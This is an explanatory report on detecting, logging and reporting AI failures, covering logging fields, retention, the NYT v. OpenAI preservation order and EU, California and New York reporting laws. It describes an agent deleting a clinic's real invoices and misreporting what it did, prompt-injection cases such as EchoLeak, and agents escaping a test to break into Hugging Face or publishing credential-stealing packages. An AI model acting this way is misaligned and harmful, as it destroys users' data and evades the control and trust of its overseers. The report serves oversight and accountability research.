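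Journalists can talk to the person who was harmed and learn what happened after the conversation ended, which a log search cannot show. Publicity also makes a report hard for a company to ignore. But journalists choose stories for their newsworthiness. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events. A hiring system that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants may never produce a story, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

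Lawsuits are probably the slowest channel, since a claim normally comes after a serious injury has occurred and someone has linked it to a product. But a family that sues can connect a series of chats to a death that the company had no way of observing, and several lawsuits can reveal a pattern. OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the claimants' lawyers intend to file more.

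### How often do developers find their own failures?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how failures are discovered, using the AI Incident Database. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and pure misinformation. Internal monitoring detected only 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

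That 5% is almost certainly too low for failures overall, because faults that a company finds and quietly fixes rarely make the news and so rarely get into the database. Microsoft's records also covered internal incidents, and monitors found about 62% of incidents there, though these were mostly breakdowns. The share of harmful outputs that developers discover themselves is unknown.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of other incidents. They conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly a direct cause of it.

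This comparison is close to circular. The researchers judged compliance with Article 72 by looking for evidence of monitoring, and one of the two kinds of evidence they used was how the incident came to light. An incident that monitoring had detected was therefore likely to be judged compliant. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for this overlap. The counts are also small, at 21 of 24 incidents and 24 of 456.

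The other evidence came from an automated keyword search of the incident reports, and the researchers did not check the results against expert judgments. A company that monitored its system carefully would fail if no journalist mentioned the monitoring. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the Act was still not fully in force when the study appeared. The 5.3% is better read as a measure of how seldom public reports mention monitoring than as a rate of lawbreaking.

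Mumtaz and colleagues found signs that the system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after outsiders had exposed the harm. This figure is more useful, but it calls for some caution because it was also based on keywords, and an article about a campaigner demanding a shutdown could contain the same words as an article about a real one. Even if the true figure were half as large, companies would be withdrawing faulty systems far more often than they publicly explain them, since Richards and colleagues found only five official statements in their study of the same database.

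### What a rising incident count can mean

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that the number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that part of the rise came from closer media attention. He also said that the press covers only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of those to the database.

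Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines three separate quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use doubles and reporters catch a 50% larger share of harms, the count of reported harms triples, even though each use is as dangerous as before. A model could become safer while its count rises. To separate these effects, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm independently for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They recommend drawing no conclusion where the data are too poor. For most harms, the amount of use is unknown because developers seldom publish it.

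They tried the method on chatbot conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because one entry can cover many people, they also estimated the number of harms behind the entries, which rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each described many cases, and one of those entries relied on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A developer that measures a problem and publishes the result can therefore look much worse in such a count than one that never measured it.

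## What must be logged to reconstruct a failure?

To work out why a failure happened, investigators need records made at the time. Asking the model the same question a month later may not help, because its answers are partly random and the operator may since have changed the system prompt, the filters or the snapshot. The basic record is the output log, which stores the model's inputs, outputs and actions.

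### The fields an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what a log should contain to reconstruct a failure. Its approach draws on fields like aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the final mistake to the conditions and decisions behind it. For an AI agent, it traces incidents to the system (its training, system prompt and surrounding code), the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent found) and the agent's handling of the task, such as overlooking a warning.

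| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | Which weights produced the output? |
| System prompt version | What standing instructions did the model have? |
| Settings, such as temperature (how random the output is) | Can investigators repeat the run under the same conditions? |
| Full input, including documents and web pages | What did the model read, and who supplied it? |
| Full output, including any reasoning text | What did the model write before it acted? |
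| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, and what did the tools send back? |
| Filter decisions | Did a filter check the output, and did it let it through? |
| Permissions of the user and the agent | What could each of them do? |
| Timestamps and session identifiers | In what order did things happen, and which records belong together? |

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model, because the fault may be in the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because that code never passed it the full error message. They also want developers to log the changes in each version, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the problem. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the company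 had documented.

Many models write out reasoning steps before acting, and these can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written steps don't always match the process that produced the action.

### An agent deletes a customer's invoices

Suppose a bookkeeping company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' accounts. An employee asks the agent to delete the test invoices for one customer, a dental clinic. The agent deletes all 2,000 of the clinic's invoices and replies, "I have deleted the test invoices."

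There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Bad instruction:** the system prompt or the employee told the agent to do the wrong thing.
- **Injected text:** an outsider hid a command in something the agent read, a trick known as prompt injection.
- **Model error:** the instructions were clear and nobody interfered, but the model still chose the wrong action.
- **Excessive permission:** the agent was able to delete records that it had no need to delete.

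A full log might contain the following.

| Field | Content in this case | What it confirms or excludes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt version | "Delete only the records the employee specifies" | Excludes a bad standing instruction |
| Employee's request | "Delete the test invoices for this customer" | Excludes a request to delete everything |
| Documents the agent read | An ordinary note about opening hours | Excludes injected text, if the log includes everything the agent read |
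| Result of the search tool | 2,000 invoices, 12 of them with a "test" label | Excludes missing information as the cause |
| Call to the delete tool | "Delete all invoices for this customer" | Confirms that the agent sent the wrong command, and excludes a faulty delete tool |
| Permissions | The agent may delete any invoice without approval | Confirms excessive permission |
| Filter decision | Checked and allowed | Excludes a filter that was switched off |
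| Timestamps | Two seconds between search and deletion, under one session identifier | Makes it unlikely that a person stepped in |

This leaves model error combined with excessive permission. The model error produced the wrong command, and the permission allowed that command to destroy 1,988 real invoices. The company can restrict the permission the same day, but it has to wait for the developer to fix a fault in the weights.

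Suppose the note about opening hours had also contained a hidden command to delete every invoice. Injected text would become the leading explanation, but the log alone would not prove it, because the model might have made the same mistake anyway. Investigators could use the snapshot identifier and settings to test this, running the same snapshot 100 times on a copy of the database with the note and 100 times without it. If the agent deleted everything in 60 runs with the note and in none without it, the hidden command was almost certainly the cause. If it did so in five runs with the note and five without, the note probably made little difference. Ezell and colleagues point out that this kind of test requires access to the same model version and surrounding software, which the developer may have to provide.

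If the company had kept only the final reply, investigators would have a single sentence that fits all four explanations and doesn't mention the 1,988 real invoices. They couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted those invoices or an employee had done so a minute later. The database may have its own log of when the invoices were deleted and by which account, which would identify the agent but not explain why it deleted them. The company might then rewrite a system prompt that had nothing wrong with it and leave the agent open to the next hidden command.

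In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak, that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs and the details of the fix, outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was adequate.

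### Who holds the logs?

If the bookkeeping company rents its model through an API, neither the company nor the developer can fully reconstruct a failure without the other's records. Only the company knows the employee's identity, the agent's permissions and the state of the database before and after, while only the developer knows the model snapshot and its own filter decisions.

The developer of an open-weight model is not part of this arrangement. A company that runs the model on its own servers can record every field in the table, but if it doesn't, nobody else can supply the missing data. If the company rents servers instead, the hosting firm may have some of the records. When somebody runs the model on a home computer, the only log is on that computer, and whoever controls it may have the most reason to hide what happened.

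If an agent acts on a note it saved three weeks earlier, investigators need logs of both the session in which it wrote the note and the one in which it failed. Sidhu and colleagues report that existing memory systems for agents may not support this kind of tracing.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and AI in medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page). The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

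The Act mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list does not include the model version.

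Article 19, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

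Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could run for years without any duty to keep logs, as long as its provider made no significant design changes. It is unclear whether a new snapshot counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

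The phrase "under their control" means the developer of an open-weight model has no duty to keep logs it never receives. The duty can instead fall on the company that uses the model. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the July 2026 text of Article 25, which treats a company as the provider if it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by using a chatbot to rank job applicants. The bookkeeping agent is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not require anybody to log the deletion.

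### How long developers keep conversations

Outside the high-risk category, retention depends mainly on the developer's terms and the customer's choices. The OpenAI terms below come from *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), last updated in October 2025. The Anthropic terms are those Ezell and colleagues recorded in May 2025.

| Service | How long the developer keeps conversations |
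|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the customer's administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not stored |
| Anthropic, default | 30 days, or up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies |
| Anthropic with zero data retention | Not stored by default |

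Both companies make exceptions where the law requires them to keep data. API customers can also keep their own copies for longer, and OpenAI (2025) told a US court that these customers, not OpenAI, generally control how their records are retained.

A failure can go undetected for much longer than 30 days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September. If a customer's agent had done the same under the standard 30-day retention terms, the developer would have deleted the conversation before anyone started looking.

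The loss is less serious for a fault that keeps recurring. If the service described earlier produces 10 harmful outputs a day and nobody notices for 90 days, a developer with 30-day retention still has about 300 examples, which is plenty for finding the cause. But it has lost the other 600, so it can't identify the people who received them or tell from its logs when the fault began.

When a customer has zero data retention, the developer has nothing to examine after a failure. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. This is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it doesn't reduce model error, because a carefully vetted law firm's agent can delete the wrong file as easily as any other customer's.

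### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The conflict between evidence and privacy reached a US court in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, in which the newspaper accuses the companies of infringing its copyright. The *Times* and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that users had obtained their articles through it. They argued that users who did this were more likely than others to delete their conversations.

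On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025). The order covered consumer accounts, ChatGPT Team and most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI never stored.

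OpenAI objected on 3 June, arguing that the publishers had no evidence that people deleted chats to hide what they had done, and that a sample from the tens of billions of conversations it already kept would answer their question. It also said that users confided private matters to ChatGPT expecting to be able to delete them, and that compliance would take months of engineering work. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he held that the court could infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be infringing copyright.

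The two sides later agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to website domains the publishers had identified.

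The publishers also obtained some of the logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld orders to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and found that the magistrate judge had weighed users' privacy adequately. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Investigators of other failures may also need old logs, because once a developer has added a filter, new conversations no longer show how the model behaved without it.

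In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

The publishers' argument about deletion also matters for safety investigations. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a crime has a reason to delete the chat, as does someone ashamed of having followed its advice. If such people do delete their chats, the remaining conversations would make the model look safer than it is. But the order overrode the choices of a very large number of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the case.

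### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Ezell and colleagues favour a short default retention period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigation. Similarly, the July 2026 law lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain the data it needs to check compliance. A short default limits the intrusion for most users, but nobody can order evidence of a failure to be kept before someone notices the failure. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest longer retention from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. The same seems to apply to an agent that can delete business records.

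A developer could also keep the snapshot identifier, prompt version, permissions, tool names and times longer than the conversation, because they usually contain far less private information. A year after the invoices disappeared, those fields would still show that the agent had used the delete tool and had more access than it needed. But investigators would need the text itself to tell whether the cause was model error or injected text.

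Aggregation, in which a developer keeps only counts or summaries of many conversations, protects users better but does little to help reconstruct a failure. It can show that deletions by agents have doubled, but not why one agent deleted one clinic's invoices. A random sample is also of little use. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. Aggregation doesn't protect users completely, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from aggregated or pseudonymised data.

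Restricted access preserves the full text but limits who can read it. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the conversations it held under the order. This reduces the risk of casual snooping, but users still can't have their data erased, and a court can later let more people read it. For agents that can do irreversible damage, keeping six months of full logs under restricted access is probably worth the loss of privacy. The case is weaker for ordinary chats, because they are often more intimate and many users already keep them in their own history.

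Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the records, including the agent itself if it can write to its own log. US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer reports, although it covers the training and testing of advanced agents rather than their use by customers. One common method gives each entry a short code, called a hash, computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code:

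code of entry = hash(contents of entry, code of previous entry)

If each log entry has a code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, changing one entry changes its code and every code after it. The developer then can't rewrite the log undetected if an outside body holds a copy of the latest code. This method can detect changes to recorded entries, but not events the system never recorded. The developer can still delete a conversation on request by erasing its text and keeping only its code.

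## Which failures must be reported, to whom and how soon?

Even a complete log helps only the people who have access to it. Several laws now require AI companies to report some of this information to public authorities. Most of these laws deal with deaths, very large damage or a dangerous loss of control, so they cover few of the failures described so far. A company that finds out its chatbot has been giving poor advice for a month usually has no duty to tell any authority.

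These laws are recent. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted only China and the EU as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's mandate, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Some research published in 2026 is therefore out of date in describing the EU as the only jurisdiction with a mandate.

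The table compares the EU, California and New York duties with two steps that the US federal government took in October 2026.

| Regime and start date | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Near misses | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027 at the earliest) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | No |
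| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (2 August 2025) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Provider of a highly capable general-purpose model, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | Unclear | No |
| California, SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Rarely | Yearly anonymised summary |
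| New York, RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | The same four kinds | Developer of a frontier model, to a state oversight office | 72 hours | Rarely | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| White House demand (9 October 2026) | "Incidents involving their models" | All AI companies, to the government and those affected | "Immediately" | Not stated | Not stated in general |
| Voluntary federal practices (October 2026) | Control incidents and control near misses | Organisations training or testing advanced agents, to federal agencies | None that binds | Yes | Encouraged |

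### The two EU duties

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, providers must report serious incidents even when their AI system is only indirectly linked to the harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. For example, a provider must report an incident in which its system misreads a medical test and a doctor then makes a harmful decision based on the result. But a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European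 Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Examples include recruitment software that discriminates.

Article 73 has little to apply to yet, because the July 2026 law that postponed the logging duties also postponed the other high-risk rules.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act doesn't set a number of days, but the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

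Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers incidents. Meta declined to sign, so it must report incidents but is not bound by the code's deadlines. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

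### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of several listed dangers;
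- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*. Under the statute, the 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. ZwillGen notes that the duty covers all frontier developers, not only large ones.

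New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The law firm Wiley confirms in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Very little of this reporting reaches the public. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. New York has a similar exemption and will publish annual anonymised totals from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

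*Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, criticises how little the California law requires developers to report. A developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The state has no specific power to require a technical investigation or a follow-up. It can pass reports to the federal government, but not to other developers whose models may have the same fault.

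### What the federal government did in autumn 2026

No federal law generally requires an AI developer to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, according to a September article by Merken and Scarcella (2026), *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Some laws not written for AI still cover certain incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. A federal rule on reporting cyberattacks was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

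On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The demand came after Anthropic reported that its models had misused government websites during tests. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form.

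The statement didn't define an incident or name a penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is a much weaker basis than a statute. A developer that depends on government contracts may obey anyway. Hoefer recounts that later in October the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as significant, "uninstructed" behaviour by an agent that undermines the limits its operator set, even if it affects nobody outside. A control near miss falls short of an incident but carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

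"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If the bookkeeping agent in the earlier example deleted the clinic's invoices by mistake, the deletion probably counts as a control incident, provided the loss is "significant". It doesn't count if a hidden command in a document caused it. The company may therefore have to investigate before it can classify the event, which is awkward if it has to decide quickly whether to report.

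The practices are voluntary and mainly address training and testing, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. More measures are likely to follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users in its list of future work. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress would set a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four triggers would not require any harm to have occurred.

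### Case 1: agents break into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly, though the state laws may not have required it to tell anyone.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the incident against the shared state definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Its three conditions are all open to argument. The agents got past their restrictions, but it was unclear from the public facts whether they had tried to hide it. They were in a test at the time, though not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

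According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California's officials said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that deciding whether an incident must be reported means first judging whether a model was deceptive or whether risk has risen, which takes the information that the report is supposed to provide.

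OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, doubt that the Act's wording clearly required it to. The only harm on the Act's list that might fit is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

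A second doubt is that the Act mostly applies to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was internal. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident. Bastians and Herbosch think this probably brought the whole incident within the Act. An attack by unreleased models alone might have fallen outside it. MLex (2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act's exemption for research and testing still applies once a model escapes the test.

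OpenAI apparently did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. The Hugging Face notice is therefore not proof that the EU duty works.

### Case 2: a chatbot and one user's suicide

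If a man kills himself after a chatbot encouraged him to over weeks of conversations, the state laws almost certainly do not require a report. One death is far below the threshold of 50, no one stole the weights, and a chatbot that gives terrible answers in an ordinary conversation has not escaped its developer's control in the usual sense. The federal practices also fit poorly, because they concern agents that take actions.

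If the model is one of the most capable ones, Article 55 probably requires the provider to report the incident, and the code sets a 10-day deadline. A serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, and there is no minimum number of deaths. Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot counted as high-risk, which a general-purpose chatbot normally doesn't.

The developer usually learns of such a death from the family, a journalist or a lawyer, perhaps a year later, and the 10 days begin only then. It must also decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death or only talked to someone who was already suicidal. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 covers indirect causes but does not specify how strong the evidence must be, and a company that reports only the cases it considers proven will report very few.

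### Case 3: a mild fault that affects millions

Suppose an update makes a popular model too agreeable, so that it praises bad business plans and confirms users' suspicions about their relatives. Millions of people get slightly worse advice, but nobody can point to a particular injury. None of the laws in the table clearly requires a report, though Article 73 might if the system were high-risk and the fault amounted to large-scale discrimination.

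Such a fault can still do more damage than a single dramatic failure. Suppose it causes one additional serious injury in every 5 million conversations. In the service with 10 million conversations a day, that is two injuries a day, or 60 in a month. Each would look like an isolated case, and both the families and the company might fail to connect it with the update. The total would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law counts only harm from certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks without meaningful human involvement.

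Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes a related criticism of the Commission's draft guidance, that it assumes a single system, a single failure and a simple chain of causes. A better trigger for mild faults would combine severity with the number of people affected. For example, a regime could require developers to report any fault that changed a model's answers on health or safety for more than a million users. No regime in the table has such a rule, and the rule would need a sensible lower limit because developers change their models' answers all the time.

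### When the clock starts

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when it begins, so even a short deadline can allow a late report. For example, Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the police heard about the incident soon afterwards, in early October. Even if the incident had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have allowed roughly that timing.

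If detection takes 60 days, a company with a 15-day deadline can disclose as late as day 75, and one with a 72-hour deadline as late as day 63. New York's 72-hour rule would therefore shorten the total by only 16%. The reduction could be even smaller if the company is slow to determine that an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the final amendment, described the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that a critical safety incident had occurred.

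A strict deadline can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because the deadline starts only when they find one. LawAI therefore wants California to require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. That requirement would be hard to enforce, but it addresses the time before detection, which is the longest part of the delay.

### Why near misses matter

A rule that requires companies to report only failures that cause harm will miss most of the evidence about a weak safeguard. Suppose agents at one company try to send customers' data to outside addresses 100 times a year, and a filter stops 99 of the attempts. Under this rule the company files one report, which looks like bad luck. If near misses must be reported too, it files 100, and they show that the company depends on a single filter to stop something its agents do about twice a week.

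It is hard to define a reportable near miss. Every blocked message is a near miss in some sense, and a large developer may block millions. If all of them had to be reported, the authority would receive more reports than it could handle, and the developer with the best monitoring would look the most dangerous because it detected the most. The federal definition uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which leaves a lot to the company's judgment.

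LawAI proposes to base the main triggers on events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. A developer would then have to report a near miss only if it considers the event important to public safety, public health or national security. This limits the number of reports, but a developer could avoid reporting a near miss by deciding that it isn't important. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that group less urgent events together, which would cost companies less than reporting each one separately. That seems better for frequent, similar events like the blocked data transfers.

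### How GovAI would change the rules

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, observes that the public learned about the 2026 incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reports had little to do with it. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
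2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by testing safe harbour arrangements, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
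7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have put the Hugging Face incident under a clear reporting duty. The fourth matters because victims often can't tell whose agent did the damage, so they don't know whom to complain to. For models already in public use, the seventh is probably the most valuable, because under current state laws a government can receive a report of a fault but no plan to repair it. None of the seven would clearly cover the mild fault in the third case, since GovAI, like the legislators, is mainly concerned with severe incidents.

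Wei and Heim explain why no single set of rules can do everything. They use the literature to identify seven choices that shape a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, how the duty is enforced, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. They then look at nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries.

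The purpose of a reporting system affects most other choices in designing it. A system for holding companies to account needs names, penalties and a regulator to receive the reports. A system for learning from mistakes gets better reports if the receiver has no power to punish and the reporter can stay anonymous. SB 53 doesn't fit either purpose very well. The state can fine large developers, but it receives a short confidential notice that is of little use for assigning blame or for learning.

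Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and there was little information about how companies used it.

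### Confidential and protected reports

Aviation is the usual model for protected reporting. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within 10 days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

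Bastians and Herbosch would like something similar for AI. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still face sanctions for what it reports. They suggest the AI Office could at least promise to assume good faith when companies report everything, and to monitor those companies instead of fining them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and proposes protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

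The argument for keeping reports confidential is that a company can lose more money by publishing a failure than by hiding it. Suppose a fault has injured 100 people, and each could win $50,000 in court. If only ten of them ever connect the injury with the chatbot, the company pays $500,000. If it publishes a frank report and all 100 sue, it pays $5 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a company that thinks only about money would risk the fine rather than pay another $4.5 million in damages. A confidential report removes most of that extra cost.

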